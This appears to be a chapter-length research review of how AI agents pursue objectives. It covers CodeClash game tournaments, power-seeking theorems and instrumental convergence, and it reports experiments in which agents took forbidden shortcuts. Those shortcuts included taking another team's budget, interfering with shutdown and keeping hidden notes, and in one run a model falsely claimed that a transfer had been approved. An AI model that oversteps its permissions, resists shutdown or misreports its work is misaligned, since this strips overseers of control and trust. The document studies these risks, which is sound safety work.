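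Developers could also reward agents for handling requirements that affect one another. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on 4,670 tasks, each with several interdependent specifications. After training, two MiMo models changed more files and lines. Their cycles of editing and testing per attempt also rose, from 3.48 to 4.34 for one model and from 2.96 to 4.90 for the other. The paper interprets this as a shift from local patches towards refactoring across files.

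That training rewarded only benefits within the same task, not preparation for later requests. Changing more files may also have been necessary just to meet all the specifications. A follow-up could give programs written by the trained and untrained models to the same agent, ask for a change that neither model had seen, and compare how much work the change took in each set of programs.

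## What agents do when given only a final objective

SlopCodeBench specifies everything a program has to do but lets the agent choose the program's structure. The clinics' company could give the agent more freedom by asking only for a program that keeps working and letting the agent decide what to build, measure or ask. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) studies this kind of freedom by having language models write programs that compete in games. The agent is told to win, but not what a better program would look like.

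The models edit programs that play the games for them. In BattleSnake, for example, each model edits a Python program that steers a snake around an 11-by-11 grid to find food while avoiding walls, other snakes and its own body. The other five games are Core War (programs try to disable each other in shared memory), Halite (a contest for territory), poker, tank battles in RoboCode and robot battles in RobotRumble.

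A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, the two models separately edit their programs, using at most 30 commands, and then the programs usually play each other 1,000 times. A model whose program doesn't run loses the round unless its opponent's is broken too. The harness then copies the game records into both models' files. The models have no memory of earlier rounds except what they saved in those files. Eight models make 28 pairs, and each pair played ten tournaments in each of the six games, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

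An agent can therefore use many indirect methods, such as searching the records to find out what killed its snake, playing its new program against the old one before submitting it, or writing notes for the next round. But the prompt had already suggested several of these. It pointed to the documentation and the records of past rounds, suggested building analysis tools and creating "bot variants to test", and advised the model to leave tools and notes for later. It didn't explain how to run a trial game or what to look for in the records. CodeClash mostly tests whether and how well agents use methods they have been told about, and provides less evidence about whether they would have thought of those methods themselves.

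### Evidence and testing

Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess what the agents did in each round. An edit counted as *grounded* if something the agent had seen, such as a game record or a test result, could have motivated it. It counted as *validated* if the agent had checked it with trial games or tests. Three of the researchers assessed 100 rounds themselves, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5's on 91 per cent of grounding questions and 94 per cent of validation questions.

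The table shows the results for four of the models and their Elo ratings, which summarise how often each model beat the others. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the models could read their opponent's program.

| Model | Elo rating | Ungrounded edits (per cent of rounds) | Validated edits (per cent of rounds) | Opened opponent's code (per cent of rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
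| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | under 50 | 56 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | over 65 | 50 | 12.8 |
| o3 | 1343 | almost 80 | about 20 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | over 65 | about 20 | 52.9 |

These figures probably overstate how well the models did. The judge counted a round with no change to the main program as both grounded and validated, and an edit could count as grounded even if the agent had ignored the evidence that supported it.

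Agents also misread the evidence they did look at. In more than 17 per cent of rounds overall, and in 46 per cent of BattleSnake rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost. Typically, an agent read the first few lines of one game record and then explained a defeat that happened much later.

Testing edits before submitting them could have helped a lot. Suppose half of an agent's edits raise its chance of winning a game by 5 percentage points and the other half lower it by 5. On average, an agent that submits every edit gains nothing, while one that keeps only the good edits gains 2.5 points per round, or 25 points over ten rounds if the gains add up. With 1,000 trial games between the old and new versions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the agent could usually tell good edits from bad ones. These trials would catch most plain mistakes, though a version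 that beats the previous one wouldn't necessarily do better against the opponent.

The agents also had enough time. GPT-5 and o3 typically stopped after about 15 of their 30 commands, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely used more than 15, although unused commands had no value. Most rounds ended because the model declared that it had made all the changes it thought necessary. Models may have learned to stop early from training on tasks with a definite end, such as fixing a bug, where there is little reason to continue once the work seems finished.

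Difficulty using the terminal doesn't explain much either. More than 85 per cent of commands ran successfully, and after a failed command the next one worked more than 80 per cent of the time. An agent needs five abilities to benefit from an indirect method, and the prompt partly supplied one of them, thinking of the means. The agents that skipped testing seem to have underestimated its value or been disinclined to do it. Those that read the records but misunderstood them had trouble carrying out the method.

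But o3 came third while grounding and testing its edits less than almost any other model. Its rating is 46 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so it would be expected to win about 43 per cent of tournaments between them. It may have known enough about the games to improve its program by reasoning alone, or its rivals' analysis may have been too poor to give them much advantage. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between winning and habits such as how many files or lines a model edited, but with only eight models, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to stand out from chance.

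### Reading the opponent's program

In the main tournaments, the models couldn't see each other's code. Yang and colleagues also ran a version in which they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a copy of their opponent's program from the previous round. Only GPT-5, which looked at the copy least, improved. Its share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6 per cent, while Claude's fell by 1.8 points to 53.2 per cent and Gemini's fell by 5.5 points to 22.7 per cent.

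Yang and colleagues think this suggests that frequent inspection doesn't necessarily give an advantage. But each model played only 20 tournaments, and rounds within a tournament tend to go the same way, so changes of this size could be chance. GPT-5 might also have read its opponent's code only in the rounds where it mattered. The researchers could test this by comparing its results after rounds in which it read the code with its results after rounds in which it didn't. They could also let only one player read the other's code, since neither wins more often if both benefit equally.

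The paper calls the game Core War in one place and Halite in another. Halite seems more likely, since GPT-5 did better than Claude in this experiment, as it did in the main Halite tournaments, but did much worse than Claude in the main Core War tournaments.

### What happens after a defeat

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71 per cent of its rounds overall but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. o3 won 65 per cent overall and 26 per cent after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude won the next round less than 15 per cent of the time, and every other model less than 10 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are unable to reconsider their strategies or adapt to their opponents.

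Part of this drop would occur even if no model ever changed its program. Suppose a model plays two-thirds of its rounds against opponents it beats 95 per cent of the time and the rest against opponents it beats 20 per cent of the time. It wins 70 per cent of rounds overall. But eight in nine losses are to the stronger opponents, so it wins only 28 per cent of the rounds that follow a loss, even though its chances against each opponent never change.

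The opponent can also improve its program after each round, so a model that adapts well will keep losing if its opponent adapts equally well. Still, losing models seldom overtook their opponents. In two-player Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18.2 per cent of the time. An agent much better than its opponents at learning from defeat would have produced more reversals than that.

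### Tools that nobody used again

Some agents put effort into analysis but often did not reuse what they made. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament on average and did not use 18 of them after the round in which it made them. GPT-5 created 21 files and abandoned 15. By the end of one BattleSnake tournament, Claude had 52 files, including 13 whose names began with "analyze_". Most of these did the same thing and differed only in which game record they opened.

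A script that finds the cause of a defeat is more useful if the agent can run it again after the next one, but Claude wrote a new script each time. It had no memory of earlier rounds, so to reuse a script it first had to find it and read what it did. One script that accepted any game record, and one line about it in the notes, would have been enough. The prompt also included advice to save anything the model would hate to repeat as a script, a note or a tool. Claude wrote many notes, so it knew how to leave information for later, but it was less good at organising that information to save work.

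Claude finished first despite the clutter, while o3 created fewer than five files per tournament and so had little to reuse. Fifteen rounds with a small program may be too few for disorganised tools to hurt performance much.

Yang and colleagues also report that the models' programs became more varied over time, which they describe as substantial creativity. They compared the text of ten BattleSnake programs that the same model had written against the same opponent in separate tournaments. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of GPT-5's programs fell from 0.41 in round 1 to 0.16 in round 15. This is the only measurement in the study that resembles a count of different means, but it is a poor one because two programs can share no lines and still follow the same strategy, such as moving towards the largest open space. Fifteen rounds of small random edits would also make ten copies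 of one program less similar.

### The ladder of human programs

To compare the models with people, Yang and colleagues collected 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, ranked them by playing them against each other, and had each model work its way up the ranking. A model started with the weakest human program as its own code, played seven rounds against each opponent, and moved on to the next if it won enough rounds, including the last. Its score is the rank of the strongest program it beat in any of five runs.

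| Model | RobotRumble rank (of 58) | Core War rank (of 264) | RobotRumble Elo | Core War Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 205 | 1423 | 1641 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 201 | 1293 | 1199 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 260 | 1092 | 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 233 | 1044 | 1043 |

The appendix states that the ranking runs from weakest to strongest, and the main text calls rank 57 the best RobotRumble result. On that reading, GPT-5 mini beat all but the strongest RobotRumble program and all but the top four in Core War. But the paper also describes a substantial gap between models and human experts, and both the ICML 2026 abstract and the abstract of the full *CodeClash* paper claim that top models lose every round against expert programmers.

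The Elo ratings support the opposite reading. GPT-5 mini was the weakest of these four models in the Core War tournaments, and Claude was the strongest in both games. If rank 1 is the strongest human program, the order of the models on the ladder nearly matches their order in the tournaments, as the appendix says it does. Claude would then have beaten only the 16 weakest RobotRumble programs and the 60 weakest in Core War. The two readings lead to opposite conclusions about how close the models came to human experts, and the published results don't settle which is right. On either reading, every model beat some but not all of the human programs.

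Most models failed because they lost the last round against an opponent, not because they lost too many rounds. The human program never changed, so a model that had been winning could have kept its best version. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to untested changes and unfounded conclusions drawn from the records.

### Training a smaller model to use the evidence

If agents neglect methods that the prompt names, training might make them use those methods more. Zhang (2026), in *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, tried this with an open 30-billion-parameter model that often broke its own BattleSnake program, for example by overwriting the whole file and deleting the part that starts the program.

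Zhang took records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing BattleSnake and had Claude rewrite its reasoning at each step in three parts: the latest observation, the current goal, and the next action. The commands stayed the same. Zhang then trained a smaller model to imitate up to 430 rewritten rounds. Because the smaller model learned by imitation, the experiment doesn't help settle the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions.

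The trained model won 9 rounds against its original version, lost 3 and tied 1. It beat the larger Qwen3 Coder Plus by 12 rounds to 0, but lost all 15 rounds to Claude. These counts exclude rounds in which all 1,000 games ended the same way, which usually meant a program was broken. They might therefore omit rounds that the trained model lost by breaking its own program.

For comparison, Zhang trained another version on ordinary records from five strong models, giving more weight to rounds in which the model had checked its edits before submitting them. It lost to the original model by 6 rounds to 3, with 3 ties. The commands that each model used help to explain the difference:

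| Share of commands (per cent) | Original model | Trained on rewritten reasoning | Trained on checked edits | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up results of earlier rounds | 1.2 | 21.5 | 9.9 | 31.8 |
| Opening records of single games | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| Testing its own program | 4.9 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| Running analysis scripts | 0.0 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 12.0 |

Training on a few hundred examples was enough to make the model consult evidence more often, but evidently not to make it use that evidence well. It learned to check whether it had won, but never opened any game's record to see why. The version trained on checked edits ran analysis scripts as often as Claude did and still lost to the untrained model.

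In Zhang's early trials with about 150 examples, the results depended heavily on how many consecutive steps the model saw at once. With four steps, it beat the original model 6 rounds to 2, but with two or eight steps, it lost 12 to 1. Each comparison seems to rest on one tournament in one game, and CodeClash rounds aren't independent.

Some of the improvement might also come from a better teacher rather than from the rewritten reasoning. The successful version imitated Claude, while the ordinary imitation whose scores Zhang reports used records from Qwen models or Gemini. Zhang reports that ordinary imitation of Claude led to similar broken programs, but gives no scores for it. Training two models on the same 430 rounds, one with the original reasoning and one with the rewritten version, would separate the two explanations.

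### Higher scores from newer models

The eight models tested in CodeClash all date from 2025, and its public leaderboard still listed only those eight in March 2026, so its findings may not hold for current models. Other tests that give agents little more than an objective suggest that newer models do much better, but these tests show less about how they do it.

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports a task in which its models are told only to make code for training an AI model run faster. By the company's own measurement, the speed-up they achieved rose from about 3 times to about 52 times within a year. This is a large improvement at reaching an objective by unspecified means, but the final score doesn't show whether later models found new ways to speed up the code or made the same changes more skillfully. For example, six changes that each make code 1.2 times as fast give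 a combined speed-up of about 3. If a later model made the same six changes well enough that each gave a factor of 1.93, the combined speed-up would be about 52. Another model could reach 52 by finding changes that the first one missed. Distinguishing these cases would require a record of what each model tried.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives agents no instructions, so they have to explore to find out how each puzzle works. It therefore comes closer than CodeClash to testing whether agents can find means unaided. The best score on its standard harness rose from 0.50 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model scored 99.9 per cent on a different harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage the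 model's context.

The 37-point gap between the two harnesses shows that a score depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. An agent may discover what a switch does and fail later because it no longer has access to that discovery, and the score doesn't distinguish this from never having tried the switch. A high score does require the agent to find an adequate route through most puzzles, so the rise is good evidence that models can find means without being told. It is weaker evidence that they can find a wide range of means, because one good way of exploring might be enough for many puzzles.

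Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, comes closest to the position of the clinics' company. An agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, where it has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices, and the benchmark scores how much money it makes. An agent that found a cheaper supplier would get the same score as one that just kept the machine full, if they made the same profit, so the score doesn't measure range either. Classifying the decisions in the records of a run could show more.

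CodeClash is more informative about agents' methods than these headline scores, because Yang and colleagues examined what agents did between receiving the objective and getting the result. However, they measured how well and how willingly agents used a few named methods. They did not measure how many different useful methods an agent can find.

### An experiment that counts methods

A researcher could measure the range directly by giving many copies of an agent the same objective and recording which indirect methods each copy uses. For the booking program, the researcher would write a year of changes in advance, tell the agent only that the program has to keep working, and simulate clinic staff who answer questions. People would then classify each action by its purpose. Messaging the clinics and reading their planning calendar would both count as finding out about future changes, even if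 the commands looked different.

If an agent uses method i in a single run with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different methods it uses at least once in n runs is

R(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

Counting the distinct methods an agent uses across repeated runs applies the idea behind pass@k to methods instead of problems. Suppose one agent uses the same three methods in every run, while another has twelve and uses each with probability 0.25 per run. Both average three methods per run and could get the same final score, but after ten runs the first will have used three distinct methods and the second about 11.3 on average. Rare methods take more runs to observe. A method that an agent uses in 2 per cent of runs has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50 runs.

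Counting every method would reward agents for doing pointless things, so the researcher also has to check which methods help. The harness could save the program and the agent's conversation just before the agent uses a method, then continue several copies with the method available and several without it. A method would count only if the copies that had it needed less work over the rest of the year. This check is the expensive part, because each comparison requires enough runs to distinguish the method's effect from luck.

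Testing two more versions of the prompt, one that lists all the methods and one that orders the agent to use a particular method, would help to separate the five abilities. If the agent asks about future changes in 1 run out of 50 when the prompt suggests nothing, but in 40 out of 50 when the prompt lists asking as an option, its main problem was not thinking of asking. The CodeClash prompt resembled the version with the list, so rerunning the tournaments without the suggestions would be an easy first step.

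The researcher could also make the agent's usual method unavailable. If the clinic staff stop answering questions, an agent with a wide range of methods might study past changes to guess what comes next, while an agent with only one method would carry on without the information. The task should also include at least one useful method that can't have appeared in training, such as using an unfamiliar tool whose purpose is clear only from its documentation, because an agent could list many good practices from its training without being able to work out a new one.

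The count depends on how finely the coders divide the methods, so it would be meaningful only for comparing agents on the same task with the same categories. The coders should not know which model produced each run. They would need a separate category for methods that lower the measured workload in ways the clinics would have forbidden, such as quietly switching off a feature that is hard to maintain.

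## Means that nobody wanted

If the clinics' booking program runs short of server time in October, the agent could make the program more efficient, ask the company for more server time, or take another department's share without permission. Any of these would keep the reminders going out, and the agent could find all of them by asking what would help the program work all year. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a sufficiently capable agent will tend to take resources without permission, almost regardless of its final objective.

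### From useful states to conflict with people

Omohundro and Bostrom had observed that some subgoals suit many objectives. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further and argued that the default result of creating a superintelligent machine would be an existential catastrophe. He never set the argument out formally, as Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), but it runs roughly as follows:

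1. A highly capable system could have almost any final goal.
2. Some states would help with most final goals, such as staying in operation, keeping the same goals, and having more ability, technology and resources.
3. A capable system will therefore probably pursue those states.
4. This will bring it into conflict with people, who may want to switch it off, change its goals or use the same resources.
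5. A system that is capable enough will win that conflict.

The claim that a system could have any goal doesn't settle which goals training will produce. Developers train a model for particular tasks, and it may well end up with those tasks as its goals. Gallow considers this a fair concern but sets it aside, because he is more interested in the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would help it achieve its goals. Being a billionaire would help him with his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, with only one change left to make, restructuring the booking program would have taken more time than it saved.

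Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the reply makes an assumption about the agent's goals, which the argument is supposed to leave open. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

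Conflict is also a matter of degree. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people in other countries.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the informal step from "would help" to "will pursue" with a proof. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

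power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, V*(s) is the highest value any policy could achieve from s under R, and E averages over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

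The proof about behaviour works by rearranging rewards. For example, an agent might have to choose between permanent shutdown and settling in any one of three other states. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state where it ends up matters. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, the share would be 99 per cent.

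For the general case, Turner and colleagues pair up the rearrangements of rewards. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with an alternative's makes avoiding shutdown best, so avoidance is optimal in at least half of the rearrangements. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this guarantee to three quarters for the original paper's small example. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

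The results depend on several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.
- The outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with the same structure but different states.
- "Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally.
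- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximises long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ at 1.

The theorem counts rearrangements equally, which seriously limits how well it applies to real systems, because developers don't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. *The Veto Variable (2026)* points out that Turner has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward.

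How far ahead an agent looks also matters. If the discount factor γ is 0 and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent at a fork has no tendency to favor either branch, because it considers only the next state.

Power in this sense also needn't harm anybody. The theorems suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it removes options. A backup of the booking program keeps options open in the same way. And optimal agents don't always choose the more powerful state, because extra options are of little use to an agent that already has a quicker route to its goal. In one environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 was optimal with probability 1/3, while moving to a state with a power of 2/3 was optimal with probability 2/3.

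### Why a capable agent might not seek power

Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. On average, no outcome is more desirable than any other, and learning how much the agent wants one outcome reveals nothing about how much it wants the rest. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing resources.

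Gallow finds that an agent choosing among three or more actions is biased towards those that leave less to chance. If the agent's desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's possible expected utilities is proportional to √(ΣP²), where the P's are the probabilities of its outcomes. The square root is 1 for an action with one certain outcome and about 0.71 for an action with two equally likely outcomes. A wider spread makes an action more likely to be the best of the set and more likely to be the worst. The effect is small in Gallow's illustration, where the agent picks the three actions with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

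When the agent makes several decisions in sequence, Gallow also finds biases towards keeping its desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. He explains in an online discussion that more plans begin with an action that opens up choices, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which effect will be stronger in a particular decision. He concludes that such biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

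Gallow reaches different conclusions from Turner and colleagues partly because they describe goals differently. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, regardless of how the agent reached them. Gallow counts the choice itself as part of the outcome, so an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to acquire more computers.

A good reply to Gallow is that nobody will give an agent random desires. Companies want agents that complete long, difficult tasks, and many such tasks go better with more computing time and no interruptions. Averaging over every conceivable desire hides this. Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may have limited predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without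 knowing what the agent wants. He considers the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The claim may therefore be more useful for thinking about a hypothetical superintelligence than about an agent that maintains a booking program.

#### Whether an agent has to protect its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If the clinics' agent lets the company replace its objective, then from then on keeping the program working is no longer its goal, so it isn't failing to take a means to any goal it has.

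An objection quoted on the LessWrong page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that developers will probably build agents that judge the future by their present values. Such an agent maximises

E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)],

where V₀ is how much it values things today and sₜ is the state at time t. If the agent expects that a changed version of itself would bring about states that it now considers worse, it has a reason to resist the change. The objection also holds that people are roughly like this and that current AI systems seem to be a bit like it.

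Whether an agent protects its goals therefore depends on how those goals treat the future, not on rationality alone. The timing argument also doesn't rule out other convergent subgoals. An agent that would accept a new objective tomorrow can still take another department's server time to pursue its current one.

#### Whether frequent feedback weakens the incentive

Some researchers expect training to make dangerous subgoals less likely. Evolution gave humans sparse feedback, mainly through survival and reproduction, which left room for broad drives such as wanting power. Developers can score an AI system's behaviour far more often and correct it early, so the subgoals it learns may be narrower and easier to steer. Power-seeking theorems that assume a distant horizon would then apply poorly to such a system. MONA, which rewards each step for its immediate results and an overseer's approval,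 is an extreme version of this approach.

The best argument against relying on frequent feedback to prevent harmful means is that a useful agent must often find subgoals for tasks that no training episode covered. Restricting the means an agent can learn also makes it less capable, so developers have a reason to loosen the restrictions. Frequent feedback requires estimating success at each step, and those estimates will contain errors that training can exploit. Such feedback can reduce the reward for grabbing resources during training, but it gives less protection against an agent that works out a harmful means while doing a new task.

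### When agents took the shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested how often current agents choose unwanted means. Their benchmark contains seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut.

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get a financial audit report validated | make a transfer into a restricted reserve |
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | take another team's credits |
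| Submit a computing job before a deadline | use an account assigned to somebody else |
| Continue installing new software during maintenance | override the maintenance stop |
| Save a training run before a cost-saving shutdown | interfere with the shutdown |
| Submit an analysis before a machine is retired | interfere with the retirement or forge the submission |
| Pass on information to the next shift | keep hidden notes |

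The prompt stated the task but didn't mention the shortcut, which the agents could discover in the files and tools. Each task came in eight variants. The baseline variant forbade the shortcut and left the official route open, and most of the others changed one feature of the baseline. Ten models attempted every variant of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the files and services to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on how the agent explained itself.

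Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The researchers give counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and readers can calculate the others from the total and the reported differences.

| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9 |
| Agent told that somebody is watching | 6 | 2.9 |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 | 6.7 |
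| Success is critical | 4 | 1.9 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6 |

Of the 86 shortcuts, 54 clearly broke a rule. In 18 of the others the agent had permission, and in 14 the rule was vague. More than two thirds of the clear violations happened when the official route was blocked. Blocking it raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, whereas telling the agent that success was critical made no difference.

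The comparison between the two permitted shortcuts tests most directly whether usefulness drives the choice. Agents took the useful shortcut in 17 runs and the useless one in 1, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. If the 18 cases were equally likely to fall in either variant, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 7,000 times. This calculation overstates the evidence, because the same models and tasks recur across runs. Still, agents hardly ever took a permitted shortcut that did nothing for them, unlike the model that sometimes fetched a useless key. Permission also mattered, since agents took the useful shortcut in only 4 runs when it wasn't allowed.

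The run records also support this conclusion. Three language models examined the 86 cases, and a further review upheld 83 of them as shortcuts aimed at the task. In 74 of the 83, the agent tried the official route first, and in 69 it opened the relevant policy or a document that marked the boundary. The other three cases may be scoring errors. In two, the agent declined to interfere with the shutdown controls, and the detector apparently misread an ordinary command.

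#### Two models and three tasks

Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2 per cent, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. The three tasks involving the cloud budget, the software installation and the retiring machine accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

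The gap between the Gemini models and the rest was 14.8 percentage points, but this is uncertain because there were only seven tasks. Resampling the tasks gave a 95 per cent interval of 5.2 to 26.6. The overall rate of 5.1 per cent depends on the mix of variants. The same models would have had a higher rate on a benchmark with more blocked routes, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules at work.

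Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent long-term planning against users, but they did find misleading reports. For example, Gemini 3 Flash reported that the finance department had approved a transfer of credits when it hadn't. The records don't show whether the false claim was deliberate. Agents openly suspected a test in only 11 runs, but the researchers can't rule out unexpressed suspicions.

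In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models repeated the three most affected tasks with the official route blocked. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles instead of breaking policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did stating the specific rule in the prompt. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in none of its 9 runs, down from 7, but Gemini 3 Flash still took it in 4 of 9, down from 6. Agents may therefore be less likely to follow a rule they can find in a file than one they have just read in their instructions.

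The experiment shows that agents sometimes choose forbidden means because those means help with the assigned task. Each task had only one objective, so the experiment doesn't show that agents with very different final objectives would converge on the same means.

### How the tendency changes during training

He et al. (2025) created the benchmark InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used it to follow one model through its training. The benchmark has 76 tasks in six categories, including shutdown avoidance, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. The model describes what it would do, and a second language model scores the answer from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5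 counts as instrumental behaviour.

This test differs from the shortcut experiment because the model only writes about a situation, and some prompts lead it towards the behaviour. In one, the model plays the organiser of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and has to answer a question about indirect approaches, including steps that people might not notice. A high score may partly reflect the model's willingness to answer the question as asked.

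Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate examples, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally went through RLVR.

| Training snapshot | Instrumental answers (per cent) | 95% interval | Agreement between judges (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
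| After imitation | 25.0 | 15.8 to 35.5 | 75.0 |
| After DPO | 38.2 | 27.6 to 48.7 | 64.5 |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2 to 57.9 | 55.3 |
| RLVR, final | 11.8 | 5.3 to 19.7 | 88.2 |

Most of the rise happened during DPO, before RLVR began, although Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in RLVR followed by a decline. At the five RLVR snapshots before step 200, the rate was between 34.2 and 40.8 per cent, close to the 38.2 per cent at the start of RLVR. The peak is a single snapshot, and its interval overlaps widely with the DPO model's.

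Low agreement between the judges is another reason to distrust the peak. GPT-4o gave the main scores, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers as a check. They agreed on 68.75 per cent of answers on average, but on only 55.3 per cent at step 200. Had each marked a random 46.1 per cent of answers, they would have agreed about half the time. At the final snapshot, judges who each marked a random 11.8 per cent would agree about 79 per cent of the time, so the 88.2 per cent agreement there is less impressive than it looks.

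The decline over the whole of training is better supported. Between the imitation stage and the final model, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The paper's p-values for this comparison are inconsistent. The abstract gives 0.015 for a t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the tests in the body were for a decrease only, which makes a low p-value easier to obtain. The rate also fell in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

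The researchers also checked whether harmful-sounding prompts explained the decline. They removed the pattern in the scores that distinguished those prompts from the others, and the decline remained. But the average at every snapshot stayed the same to three decimal places, which suggests the procedure may have been unable to change the averages.

Answer length is another possible explanation. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and this model reasons before it answers. If later training made the reasoning longer, more answers might have been cut off before describing any action, which would lower the rate even if the model's inclinations stayed the same. Comparing answer lengths across the snapshots would test this.

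Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking answers to mathematics and coding problems gives a model little incentive to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. This fits the view that narrow, checkable feedback limits dangerous subgoals. That view may not apply to agents trained on long tasks where more access or computing time would improve the result. The researchers also caution that a lower rate may mean only that the model expresses such reasoning less often.

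### When the score is the final objective

In the cases so far, the unwanted means served an objective that somebody gave the agent. Training could also produce an agent whose final objective is to score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a broader family of models whose objective is to succeed in the process that selects them, or something very close to it. That process includes training, which strengthens some ways of thinking and weakens others, and the developers' choice of which model to deploy.

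Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes several aims a model may have. It may want a high reward for the whole training episode. It may care only about the discounted reward that follows its current action, which is what reinforces that action. Or it may want to be the model that does the work after deployment, even if this means giving up some reward. If training gives one reward at the end and doesn't discount it, models with either of the first two aims will behave identically, because the reward that follows each action is the reward for the whole episode.

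For such an agent, a working booking program is only an instrumental subgoal. It will split the overgrown file if its score depends on how well later changes go, and write easy tests if its score depends on passing them. A model that has only learned to return stored answers to faulty tests isn't a fitness-seeker, because it has no general aim that would lead it to new tricks.

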